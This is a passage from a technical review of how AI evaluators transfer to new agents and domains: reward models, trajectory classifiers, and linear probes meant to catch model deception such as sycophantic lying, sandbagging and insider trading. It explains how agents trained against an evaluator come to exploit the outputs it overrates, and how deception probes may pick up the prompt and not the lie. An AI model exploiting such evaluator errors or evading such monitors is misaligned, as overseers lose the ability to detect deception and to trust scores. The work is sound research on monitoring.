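Shi and colleagues' fine-tuned judge, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, did worse than the decision trees in the same test on SWE-bench Verified. At a threshold of 0.95, it decided 18.7% of runs and was right on 90.7% of them, compared with 34.8% and 95.0% for the trees. Judges that read text directly might still handle new agents better, because they don't depend on a program to extract the right features. This model is very small by current standards, so a larger one might do better.

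Singh and colleagues' experiment on answers to maths questions better measures how much staleness hurts a judge's performance. Their older models solved 17% to 26% of the problems on a single attempt, and their newer ones solved 42% to 50%. Both test sets used the same questions, and a judge got credit only if it preferred the correct answer when the pair was shown in either order.

The gain from retraining a judge on newer answers depended on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the judge learns to imitate correct verdicts, produced only small gains. Direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of correct and incorrect verdicts, produced the 7.6-point gain mentioned earlier for a judge with 24 billion parameters, and a 4.3-point gain for one with 8 billion. The retrained judges assessed older answers about as well as the judges they replaced. Retraining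 from scratch may be unnecessary, because a single extra pass of training on newer answers gave two of the three judges nearly all of the benefit.

These figures may understate the problem for a model from a new family, because the newer models in each judge's test came from the same families as the older ones. For example, Gemma 3 replaced Gemma 2, and Qwen 2.5 replaced Qwen 2.

Evaluators aren't always less accurate on output from newer generators. The reward model for AI-generated video in *SoliReward* (2025) judged physical plausibility and distortion with 78.5% accuracy on a held-out part of its own dataset and 80.1% on videos from recent generators such as Veo 3, which the paper treats as out-of-domain. However, the two sets used different prompts, so the newer videos may have been easier to judge.

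Many evaluators of coding agents are still not tested on unseen agents. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-Critix*, trained a 30-billion-parameter judge that reads a full trajectory, explains its reasoning and decides whether the agent solved the issue. It was 78% accurate on more than 43,000 runs from issues absent from its training data. Always answering "solved" would have scored 66%, the share of successful runs in the test set. All training and test runs came from one model in one scaffold, so the result shows that the judge works on new issues but provides no evidence about new agents. Hu and Chong list runs from other models and scaffolds as future work.

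### When the agent learns from the evaluator's score

In all of these tests, the agents were new to the evaluator, but nobody had built or chosen them to score well on it. A new model's habits may happen to confuse an evaluator into judging it too generously or too harshly. But when a team trains an agent on the evaluator's score, or uses the score to choose which attempts to keep, the process favours whatever scores highly, including failures that the evaluator mistakes for successes.

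Selection alone can produce this effect, as the *SWE-RM* experiments with larger batches suggested. Suppose an agent solves a task in half of its attempts, and an evaluator ranks every success above every failure, except for the 1% of attempts that are failures but get the highest scores of all. This evaluator has an excellent AUROC of 0.98. If we generate 10 attempts and keep the one with the highest score, it succeeds about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for an attempt picked at random. With 100 attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one is an overrated failure, so the success rate drops to 37%, although neither the agent nor the evaluator has changed.

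Training has a similar effect on the agent itself. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) explains it with a standard form of reinforcement learning, which rewards high scores but penalises the agent for moving too far from its original behaviour. The best policy under this objective gives an output y the probability

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π₀ is the original policy, r is the evaluator's score, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two outputs were equally likely at first and both deserve a score of 0.6, but the evaluator gives one of them 0.9 by mistake. With β = 0.1, training makes the overrated output exp(3), or about 20, times as likely as the other. Underrating has the opposite effect, since it makes an output rarer. The evaluator therefore meets more and more of the cases that it overrates.

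In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

The same thing has since happened with an agent. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained a small language model to play ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The agent learned from a process reward model trained on 10,000 of the agent's earlier runs. After 400 training steps, the agent's success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while its learned reward on validation data kept rising. Choudhury also trained several reward models on different parts of the data,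 hoping they would disagree once the agent began to exploit errors, but all their scores rose too.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also provides direct evidence that evaluators become less accurate on the outputs that training produces. It sorted a language model's responses during training by whether the original model could plausibly have written them. In three training runs, the reward model was right on 72% to 76% of comparisons involving plausible responses, but on only 58% to 62% of those involving implausible ones. Guessing would score 50%. The share of implausible responses grew during training.

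Such outputs don't always look unusual, though. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), some training settings moved a model's responses closer to the reward model's training data, yet an ensemble of reward models became less certain about them.

A held-out test on independently built agents can't measure this kind of shift. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) makes a similar point about fixed benchmarks for reward models. During training, a reward model scores only the outputs of the model being trained, so its accuracy on other models' outputs may be misleading.

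Gill and colleagues encountered this gap when they used Precog-RM to save computing power in reinforcement learning. Their system stopped a run once its confidence in the predicted outcome reached a threshold, and gave the agent that prediction as its reward. They chose their settings by replaying the system on runs from ordinary training, where it understated the average reward by only 0.04 at a threshold of 0.8. But the agents in those runs had learned from true rewards, so the replay couldn't reveal errors that appear only when an agent learns from predictions.

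Gill and colleagues then trained agents with the system switched on. In the version that used labelled runs collected in advance from a different model, the threshold of 0.8 cut computation by 47%, and the agent succeeded on 31.9% of test tasks, compared with 35.0% for ordinary training. A threshold of 0.7 cut computation by 63%, and the agent succeeded on 28.3%. With three training runs per setting and a standard deviation of over three points, the smaller drop could be chance. The larger one looks real, but ordinary prediction errors could explain it, so it doesn't show that the agent had learned to exploit the evaluator. They could have tested for exploitation by letting a random sample of the stopped runs finish and checking whether the predictions got worse as training continued.

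The most direct remedy is to keep labelling the agent's runs as it changes. Choudhury did this in rounds, training a new reward model on the latest agent's runs before training the agent further. The agent's success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then to 85.8% and 88.1%. Each round needed 10,000 new runs with known outcomes, which are easy to collect in a game.

A milder version of the problem can affect teams that never train on the score. If a team tries 20 prompts with Shi and colleagues' system and keeps the one with the highest early-stopped score, it will tend to pick a prompt whose runs the classifier overrates. Running the few highest-scoring prompts to completion before choosing one would catch many of these mistakes and take only modest extra compute.

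## How well do evaluators work in domains they were not trained on?

When an agent moves to a new benchmark, few of the patterns an evaluator learned on the old one may still apply. Among trajectory classifiers, Precog-RM provides the best evidence, because Shi and colleagues' method needs labelled runs from the benchmark it judges. Researchers have tested probes more often, but the results vary much more.

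### Precog-RM on unseen benchmarks

Gill and colleagues trained versions of Precog-RM on one, two or all three of their benchmarks and tested every version on new tasks from all three. The table shows AUROC averaged over their three models. Results on benchmarks absent from the training data are in italics.

| Trained on | Customer service | Function calling | Clinical diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
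| Customer service | 0.923 | *0.745* | *0.619* |
| Function calling | *0.763* | 0.879 | *0.617* |
| Clinical diagnosis | *0.796* | *0.777* | 0.793 |
| Customer service and function calling | 0.919 | 0.872 | *0.623* |
| Customer service and clinical diagnosis | 0.915 | *0.763* | 0.793 |
| Function calling and clinical diagnosis | *0.816* | 0.869 | 0.798 |
| All three | 0.908 | 0.870 | 0.789 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.678 |

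In each column, every score in italics is lower than every score from a version trained on that benchmark. The gap is 0.10 to 0.26 according to the paper's text, but 0.09 to 0.18 according to the printed scores.

All nine of Precog-RM's results on unseen benchmarks are 0.01 to 0.07 below those of an untrained network (last row). One of these results, 0.763, looks like fairly good transfer if the baseline is 0.5, but the eight labelled runs that Precog-RM gets for each task are useful even to an untrained network. Random weights scramble the text encoder's numbers, but runs with similar actions and observations tend to stay close together, so a new run still tends to be nearer to the average of the runs with the same outcome.

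An even simpler method does about as well as the random network. It averages the encoder's output over each run and checks whether a new run is more similar to the average success or the average failure. With eight labelled runs per task, it scored 0.825, 0.801 and 0.722 on the three benchmarks. A developer with that many labelled runs per task on a new benchmark would therefore do better with this method than with a version of Precog-RM trained elsewhere.

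Gill and colleagues think that training on other domains overwrites useful structure in the encoder's output, which random weights leave intact. Their preliminary study supports this. They trained Precog-RM on one model's customer-service runs for 800, 4,000 or 8,000 episodes, each simulating one prediction problem. Average AUROC on the other two benchmarks fell from 0.740 with an untrained network to 0.716, 0.687 and 0.661 respectively. On new customer-service tasks from the same model, it rose from 0.826 without training to 0.891, 0.906 and 0.891. A developer who checked only the customer-service results would have picked 4,000 episodes and missed the drop on the other two benchmarks. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

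Training on two benchmarks from other domains was hardly better than training on one. On clinical diagnosis it raised the score from 0.619 to 0.623, and on function calling the score fell between the two single-benchmark scores. By contrast, when evaluators were tested on new models, adding a second training model recovered more than half of the loss. But Gill and colleagues had only three benchmarks, so their experiment can't show whether training on ten or twenty would help.

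Including the target benchmark in the training data solves the problem. The version trained on all three benchmarks scored within 0.015 of the specialist on each one. Gill and colleagues describe the extra data as essentially free, since reinforcement learning produces labelled runs anyway, but a team that only wants to evaluate agents would have to pay for those runs. For each model and benchmark, Gill and colleagues used training data from 36 to 99 tasks with 50 runs per task, or roughly 1,800 to 5,000 runs.

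Scores on clinical diagnosis are also low because the trajectory doesn't fully determine whether the diagnosis is right. Because an agent can often diagnose a patient from its own medical knowledge, whatever tests it orders, Gill and colleagues evaluated only cases where removing the tests clearly lowered the success rate. In a separate experiment on 20 cases per model, they regenerated each final diagnosis ten times from the same history. In 17% to 34% of runs, some of the ten diagnoses were right and others wrong, so even a perfect evaluator of the trajectory could reach an AUROC of only 0.89 to 0.95. This limit applies to every score in the column, including the untrained network's, so it can't explain why training on other domains did worse than no training.

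### Truth probes and two unusual kinds of lie

Researchers can apply a trained probe to a new domain without labels from that domain, so 0.5 is a more reasonable starting point for probes. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran one of the broadest tests of this kind in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, using the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

They began with five kinds of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
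- empirical (the boiling point of water at sea level)
- logical (a valid inference)
- fictional (who carried the One Ring)
- ethical (whether an action is wrong).

The ethical set has 4,000 examples, and each of the others has about 1,200. The false statements in those four sets use negation, changed quantities or substituted facts, so a probe can't succeed only by detecting the word "not". In all of these sets, the researchers supply each statement as if it were the model's own reply and record the hidden states, so the false statements are not lies the model generated itself.

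In Ying and colleagues' sycophantic lying dataset, the model writes its own answers. They first asked it science and maths questions to find out what it believed, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who stated an answer. If the expert's answer differed from the model's and the model switched to agree, the reply counted as a lie. The matching honest reply came from the same question and expert biography, but with the expert endorsing the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe that merely detects agreement would score 0.5.

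The expectation-inverted dataset puts true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. The true statements count as lies because the user expects false ones. This label is debatable, and a developer who only wants to catch false statements might prefer a probe that fails this test. Ying and colleagues also used three existing honesty benchmarks, in which the model generates its own responses in scenarios that encourage it to lie. The scenarios are insider trading, role-play, and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test).

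Probes scored above 0.95 on new examples from their own training domain. The cross-domain results were much less uniform:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Any of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |

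The five kinds of truth transferred well to one another and to most of the honesty benchmarks. The score of 0.28 is well below chance, which is less surprising because the training labels mark true statements as lies.

Ying and colleagues then trained a single probe on all the domains together, and it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. The first direction they extracted from the combined data also classified 85% to 100% of cases correctly, depending on the domain. This shows that one linear probe can work across all these domains, so the failures between pairs of domains don't mean that the model lacks a shared signal. But the probe had trained on examples from every domain in the test, so this isn't evidence of transfer. A more informative test would be to train a probe on every domain except sycophantic lying and then test it on sycophantic lying. The geometry of the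 probes' weights predicts which pairs will transfer, but calculating it requires data from the target domain.

The strong results among the five kinds of truth are probably slightly too high, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer, probe type and other settings by how well probes transferred among those same five datasets. They didn't tune for transfer to sycophantic lying, so another layer might do better there.

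Further training of the language model can also change how well a probe works in a new domain. Ying and colleagues compared the 70-billion-parameter chat model with its base version, which has had no training as an assistant. Probes trained on truth datasets scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model. They used a different probe setting here, so the 0.62 isn't directly comparable with the 0.55 above. Even if a developer refits a probe on the same labelled data for each new version of a model, it may not work in the same domains as before.

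### Deception probes that may be detecting the prompt

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found much worse transfer between different kinds of deception. The experiments used four sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, with between 1 and 27 billion parameters. They covered three datasets: factual questions that the model answers under an instruction to be honest or to lie, role-play in which a character deceives someone, and answers that contradict the model's apparent beliefs. Probes scored at least 0.98 on the dataset they came from. These are their scores on the other two:

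| Trained on → tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies → role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Instructed lies → contradicted beliefs | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play → instructed lies | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play → contradicted beliefs | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs → instructed lies | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
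| Contradicted beliefs → role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

Kumar predicted that if a single direction encoded deception, every transfer score would reach 0.90. None of the 24 did, and 11 were below 0.5. Kumar also concludes that kinds of deception become more distinct as models grow. The evidence is weak, because the average transfer score rises from 0.53 to 0.58 over the three smaller models and falls only for the largest, to 0.42.

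Low scores like these could result from the choice of layer. Kumar's probes read the layer that worked best on their own training data, but the target domain's signal might be clearest at another layer. To check this, Kumar retrained the 12B and 27B probes on the same source data, using the layer that worked best for the target. Most of the failure remained, with average transfer scores of 0.663 for the 12B model and 0.574 for the 27B model, which were 0.34 and 0.43 below in-domain performance.

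Kumar's claim that the choice of layer has no effect is less clear. Kumar compares the new averages with earlier ones of 0.711 and 0.602, which should match the table above. But the table's averages for those two models are 0.575 and 0.418, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If the table is right, changing the layer improved transfer by 0.09 and 0.16.

Kumar's most important result suggests that the probe detects something other than lies. When the models were told to lie in response to factual questions, 29% to 41% of their replies still contained the correct answer. For example, the 4B model was told to lie about which mammal builds a lodge, but its reply named the beaver. A probe that detected lies should score worse on these replies, because they are labelled deceptive but contain the truth. Yet the 4B probe scored 0.998 on successful lies and 0.999 on failed ones, and the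 27B probe scored 1.000 and 0.998.

The check for successful lies only searched for the exact text of the expected answer, so it counted one reply as a lie for saying "World War II" instead of "WWII". But an error like this can't explain why the probe scored nearly 1 on both groups.

The probe therefore seems to detect that the model is working under a deceptive instruction. Kumar points out that this signal could be an internal intention to deceive, which would be useful to a monitor, or simply a trace of the prompt in the hidden states. Results from the early layers give some support to the second explanation. In all four models, AUROC exceeded 0.98 within the first fifth of the layers, well before the model would need to settle on an answer. Because of this concern, Kumar excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing where to probe. Nyoma similarly found that a lie probe trained on geography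 scored at least 0.965 on science at every layer, though both subjects used the same lie template.

A new style of writing can also count as a new domain. Kumar asked the models to answer the same kind of factual questions in eight styles, such as those of a pirate, a small child and a robot. Probes trained on plain answers averaged 0.759 on the styled answers for the 4B model and 0.485 for the 27B model. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four, the averages were 0.979 and 0.983. Kumar concludes that the original failure came from narrow training data.

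However, the second experiment also used a different layer of the 27B model, layer 34 instead of layer 27. At layer 34, a probe trained only on plain answers already scored 0.921 on the four unseen styles, compared with 0.485 at layer 27. Adding styles to the training data raised this by only 0.06, so most of the improvement came from the change of layer rather than from training the probe's weights on more styles. Varied data may still have helped to find the better layer, because Kumar reselected the layer during the augmented training.

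### Why did earlier deception probes seem to transfer so well?

The most influential positive result comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which trained a probe on simple facts and applied it to much more complicated scenarios on Llama-3.3-70B. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on datasets such as insider trading and sandbagging, and Kumar cites 0.999.

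Natarajan and colleagues describe training such a probe on pairs of examples in which the same factual statement follows an instruction to pretend to be either honest or deceptive. The probe learns to tell which instruction preceded the statement. It ignores the statement's last five tokens so that it can't learn whether the statement turns out to be true. This training is meant to teach the probe to recognise an intention to deceive. But the two versions of an example differ only in the prompt, so a probe that detected only that difference would also do well in training.

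This could explain why such a probe fails on Ying and colleagues' expectation-inverted statements, as probes from earlier work did. Every statement in that set follows nearly the same deceptive instruction, so a probe that responds only to the instruction cannot separate the two classes.

Results disagree partly because researchers test on different domains. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with the original pair of prompts on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model, and found a mean AUROC of only 0.689 across ten datasets. The probe scored 0.984 on a game where the prompt explicitly tells the model to lie, but 0.374 on a dataset where the model is pressured to deny facts it knows. Explicit encouragement to lie isn't enough for good transfer, though, because the same probe scored 0.518 on a sandbagging dataset.

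The language model's size may matter too, since the original result used a model with 70 billion parameters. But Kumar's comparison of four sizes of Gemma 3 gives little sign that probes transfer better in larger models, at least up to 27 billion parameters. Ying and colleagues also used Llama-3.3-70B, and probes from earlier work still failed on sycophantic lying.

The training data also matters. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' datasets, but trained their probe on role-play instead of simple facts and used Llama-3.1-8B. The probe scored 0.874 and 0.706 on the two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars dropped responses that a language model had marked as ambiguous, so the remaining cases were probably easier than those a deployed monitor would encounter.

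Even the wording of the training prompts has a large effect. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of facts accounted for 2.5%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the prompts accounted for 71.0%. A probe's reported transfer may therefore depend heavily on how its developers worded a sentence or two of the training prompt.

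Given this sensitivity, one option is to choose a different prompt for each kind of deception. Using the best of 23 specialised prompt pairs for each dataset raised Natarajan and colleagues' average from 0.689 to 0.797, but they picked each pair by its result on that dataset and acknowledge that this is an upper limit. The best single probe, chosen on small samples from three of the ten datasets, averaged 0.721. Matching the prompt to a type of deception known in advance did improve results on synthetic data, but a monitor for a deployed agent usually lacks that information.

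In most of these cases, the hidden states contain the missing information. Probes trained on the target data scored at least 0.993 on nine of Natarajan and colleagues' ten datasets, and between 0.869 and 0.950 on Yoo and Skapars' three. These scores show that a linear probe with the right weights could separate the cases. They don't prove that the model represents deception clearly, because the probes might also rely on quirks of their own dataset.

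### How far do trajectory classifiers and probes agree?

Both kinds of evaluator work well when their training data includes the target domain, and neither performs much worse when trained on several domains at once. For a developer who has labels from the target domain, including them in training is more useful than searching for a single source domain that transfers everywhere.

In both cases, in-domain performance predicts transfer poorly. All of Kumar's probes were nearly perfect on their own datasets, yet their scores on other datasets ranged from 0.147 to 0.874. Precog-RM's weakest in-domain specialist, trained on clinical diagnosis, transferred better to an unseen benchmark than either of the others.

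The main disagreement is whether transfer to a new domain ever works. Some probes transfer extremely well with no labels from the target domain, while Precog-RM never beat its untrained baseline on a new benchmark. Part of this difference arises because researchers use "domain" to mean different things. For example, definitional and empirical truths are both short statements in the same format, and are far more alike than a customer-service conversation and a medical interview. Probes often get mediocre results too when the scenarios differ more, such as role-play and sandbagging.

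It is also unclear whether training on more source domains helps. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), cited by Ying and colleagues, found that truth probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly to new tasks, while probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy. Precog-RM gained almost nothing from a second foreign benchmark, but two benchmarks are far fewer than 40 datasets. It would be worth repeating Gill and colleagues' experiment with many more benchmarks before concluding that trajectory classifiers can't learn anything general about success.

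Fine-tuned language models have one advantage over both, because a developer can describe the new task to them in words. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained models on many classification tasks, each with its own written instructions. This improved performance on unseen tasks in adjacent domains, but only partially. When the kind of data stayed the same but the instructions changed completely, the trained models sometimes failed to follow the new instructions, a failure that testing only on new domains would miss. For example, a monitor trained to find security bugs in coding transcripts might do badly when asked to look for deception in the same transcripts. Mixing general instruction-following examples into the training reduced the problem.

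## Why does transfer fail, and can the failure be predicted?

An evaluator learns a relation between its input and a label such as success or failure. Four problems can make that relation less useful for a new agent or domain, and labelled runs from that agent or domain can fix three of them.

| Problem | Agent example | Do labelled target runs repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs change, but any given input still means the same | A new scaffold makes the agent plan for 20 steps before its first edit | Yes, and unlabelled runs are sometimes enough |
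| The base rate changes, but successes and failures each look the same as before | A team switches to a weaker model, which succeeds less often | Yes, usually with few labels |
| The evaluator's input doesn't determine the label | The same patient interview can lead to a right or a wrong diagnosis | No |
| The relation between input and label changes | Skipping the tests used to go with failure and now goes with success | Yes, and other methods work only under extra assumptions |

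Real transfers usually mix these problems. A weaker model succeeds less often, for example, but its runs also look different.

### When the inputs or the base rate change

Shi and colleagues extract several features from each run, including the step at which the agent first edits a file. Suppose this always happened between steps 3 and 12 in the training runs, and a new scaffold's planning phase delays it to step 25. A decision tree splits each feature at cut-offs within the range of its training data, so it treats step 25 like step 12. Labelled runs from the new scaffold would show whether that is right. If the training data instead contains a few runs with late edits, a developer may not need new labels. Unlabelled runs from the new scaffold show how common late edits have become, and the developer can give the old runs with late edits more weight in training.

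Agent logs can change format without losing information about the outcome. Gill and colleagues converted the logs of their function-calling benchmark into steps in two ways. For two of the models, each tool call became its own step, while for GPT-5-mini, all the calls in one turn became a single step. When they compared the two formats on 48 sets of runs, the AUROCs agreed to within 0.01. An evaluator trained on one format might still do badly on the other.

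A change in the base rate has a simple correction. If successful runs look the same as before, and so do failed runs, Bayes' theorem gives

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)],

where π is the share of runs that succeed and odds are p/(1 − p). The strongest and weakest models in Gill and colleagues' study had reported success rates of 78.9% and 25.1% on the same customer-service tasks. If a calibrated evaluator trained on the strong model gives a run an 80% chance of success, the corrected figure for the weak model is only 26%. The correction keeps the runs in the same order, so AUROC stays the same, but thresholds and calibration can go badly wrong without it.

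*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) estimates the new class shares without labels. Like other such methods, it assumes that each class looks the same in the source and the target. That is doubtful for agents, because a strong model's failures may be long attempts that nearly worked, while a weak model may fail by calling the wrong tool at the start.

It is safer to label some of the new agent's runs and count the successes, but the runs must be a random sample. Precog-RM's labelled runs would not work, because they contain four successes and four failures by design, whatever the agent's real success rate.

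### When the trajectory doesn't settle the outcome

In AgentClinic, the clinical benchmark that Gill and colleagues used, an agent plays a doctor who questions a simulated patient, orders tests and then makes a diagnosis. The evaluator reads everything except the last turn. Including that turn would make the task trivial, because the labelled successes for the same patient all end with the correct diagnosis. The evaluator must therefore predict the diagnosis from the interview, but the same interview can lead to different diagnoses.

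Gill and colleagues measured how much this matters by regenerating final diagnoses, as described earlier. For each model, they took 10 runs of each of 20 cases and generated 10 new diagnoses per run. They estimated the chance of success from a run's history as the share of its new diagnoses that were correct. An evaluator that reads only the history can do no better than to use this chance as its score, so the AUROC of that score is a ceiling for such evaluators.

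| Model | Runs with all ten diagnoses right or all ten wrong | Runs with three to seven right | AUROC ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 34% | 0.887 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 28% | 0.918 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 61% | 17% | 0.948 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 95% | 3% | 0.994 |

A simplified example shows why the AUROC ceiling is below 1. Suppose half of an agent's interviews give it an 80% chance of a correct diagnosis and the other half give it a 20% chance. An evaluator that predicts these chances exactly scores each run 0.8 or 0.2. A randomly chosen success scores 0.8 80% of the time, and a randomly chosen failure scores 0.2 80% of the time. The evaluator therefore ranks the success higher in 64% of success–failure pairs and ties in 32%. Ties count half, so its AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. More labels can't raise this, because the scores already use all the information the interview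 contains about the outcome.

The ceiling explains only part of Precog-RM's weak results on this benchmark. With about 33 labelled runs per task, Precog-RM scored 0.781 for GPT-5-mini, 0.777 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.865 for Qwen3. Those scores are 0.08 to 0.14 below the ceilings, so the ceiling accounts for roughly 40% to 50% of the gap to a perfect score. This estimate is approximate because the main results come from cases where the agent clearly depends on its tests, and Gill and colleagues don't say whether the 20 resampled cases met this condition.

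The ceiling also depends on the agent, which makes it hard to compare an evaluator's scores across agents. An evaluator could score higher on GPT-5.6-Terra than on GPT-5-mini simply because GPT-5.6-Terra nearly always reaches the same diagnosis from the same evidence, and a developer might mistake the higher score for excellent transfer.

The only real fix is to give the evaluator more relevant information. Gill and colleagues tested this on the customer-service benchmark by adding the agent's private reasoning, which only Qwen3 made available. The best simple classifier scored 0.910 without the reasoning and 0.906 with it. But success on that benchmark depends largely on the final state of a database, so the reasoning might still help on clinical cases, where the agent has to weigh the evidence before it answers.

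### When the evaluator relies on the wrong signal

The relation between input and label can also change. Shi and colleagues' features include whether an agent submitted its work without testing it. A weak agent might do this because it has given up, and a stronger agent because the fix is a single obvious line. A classifier trained on the weak agents would then mark down some of the strong agent's best runs, and training it on more runs from the weak agents would make it more confident in doing so.

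Yoo and Skapars studied a similar problem in deception probes. They asked whether the role-play probe described earlier did worse on new datasets because the hidden states lack the relevant information or because the probe has learned the wrong weights.

They first used principal component analysis to find the 100 directions along which the role-play hidden states varied most, then trained new probes on each target dataset using only those components. With cross-validation, these probes scored 0.936 on the harder insider-trading dataset, 0.950 on the easier one and 0.869 on sandbagging, compared with 0.706, 0.874 and 0.606 for the role-play probe. Even this small set of components, chosen from the role-play data, therefore contained the information needed for the target datasets, but the role-play probe had learned a direction that didn't carry over to them.

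Yoo and Skapars then asked whether a probe trained on role-play data would learn better weights if it used fewer components. Starting with none, they repeatedly added whichever component most improved AUROC on labelled target examples. They still fitted the weights only on role-play data, and they tested the probe on target examples not used for selection. With about 15 components, AUROC on the harder insider-trading dataset rose from 0.706 to 0.929. On sandbagging, it rose from 0.606 to 0.832 with about 14 components.

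The role-play data was therefore good enough to set their weights once target labels had identified the right components. Neither of two simple ranking rules found those components reliably. Choosing the components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily gave about the same transfer as the original probe. Choosing those that a target-trained probe weighted most heavily worked on the harder insider-trading dataset but fell below chance on sandbagging.

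Using a language model to select components worked better, without any target data. Yoo and Skapars had the model read the role-play examples at the two extremes of each component, describe the contrast between them, and rate how well that contrast would generalise. They kept the 19 components that got the top rating in two separate rounds. A probe that used only these components scored 0.881 on the harder insider-trading dataset, closing 78% of the gap to selection guided by target labels, but it scored 0.662 on sandbagging, closing only 25%. The idea is promising, but they tested it on one language model and one source dataset.

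Ying and colleagues provide further evidence that a probe can work well in its own domain but fail in others. They extracted the directions that worked across all their truth and lying datasets, removed them from the hidden states, and trained a new probe on each domain. These probes were accurate on their own domain but near chance on most others. An ordinary probe can use both general and domain-specific directions, and testing it only on its own domain can't show how much it relies on each.

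### How the angle between two probes determines transfer

A simple model shows how a probe's direction affects its score. Suppose the hidden states of positive and negative cases in the target domain follow Gaussian distributions with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance matrix Σ. Let δ = μ₁ − μ₀. A probe trained on the source domain has weights w and gives a hidden state x the score w·x.

Pick one positive and one negative case at random. The difference between their scores is Gaussian, with mean w·δ and variance 2wᵀΣw. AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, so

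AUROC = Φ(w·δ / √(2wᵀΣw)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The best possible direction for separating the two target classes is v = Σ⁻¹δ. This means that δ = Σv, and therefore w·δ = wᵀΣv. Now define

c = wᵀΣv / (√(wᵀΣw) · √(vᵀΣv)) and d = √(vᵀΣv).

The number c is a covariance-weighted cosine between the source probe's direction and the best target direction. It lies between −1 and 1, and gives more weight to directions along which the target data varies more. The number d is the distance between the two target classes along the best direction, measured in standard deviations. Substituting both into the formula gives

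AUROC = Φ(c·d/√2).

With d = 3, a source probe that points in the best direction (c = 1) has an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC falls to 0.74 at c = 0.3 and to 0.26 at c = −0.3. The hidden states are equally informative in all three cases, and only the probe's direction differs.

This derivation is idealised, since real hidden states needn't be Gaussian or have the same covariance in both classes. But Ying and colleagues found a very similar pattern in practice. Across pairs of training and test domains, a linear fit on a covariance-weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

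The ordinary cosine predicts transfer less well because it counts every coordinate equally. Hidden states in the 70-billion-parameter model have 8,192 coordinates, but the data varies mainly along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can differ greatly in the remaining directions and still give almost the same scores. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of domains, including some with excellent transfer.

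The cosine with an R² of 0.98 uses the covariance of all the target cases together, which includes the gap between the two classes, whereas the c in the derivation uses only the covariance within each class. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) explains why this difference matters. Let s = c·d. For balanced and well-separated classes, the full-covariance cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²). AUROC is Φ(s/√2). Both curves flatten as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. At s = 0.9, the cosine is 0.41 and AUROC is 0.74, and at s = 3 they are 0.83 and 0.98. The relation between the within-class cosine and AUROC is a curve, and a straight line fits it less well (R² = 0.83).

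The near-linear relation held in all eight of their experimental conditions, which covered three language models, several layers, and datasets on truth, gender classification and general language tasks. R² was at least 0.93 in every condition, whereas with the ordinary cosine it fell as low as 0.06.

d = 3 is only an illustration, and their measured values were all above 20. At d = 20, a cosine c of 0.045 would give an AUROC of 0.74, which requires c = 0.3 at d = 3. The measured values are probably too high, though, because they come from the data used to fit the target direction. That data often has fewer examples than the hidden state has coordinates, so even chance differences can make the classes look far apart.

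The straight-line relation also weakens when one class is rare. In simulations that varied the share of positives from 50% to 0.4%, R² fell to 0.84. This matters for monitoring because deception is probably rare in most deployed agents.

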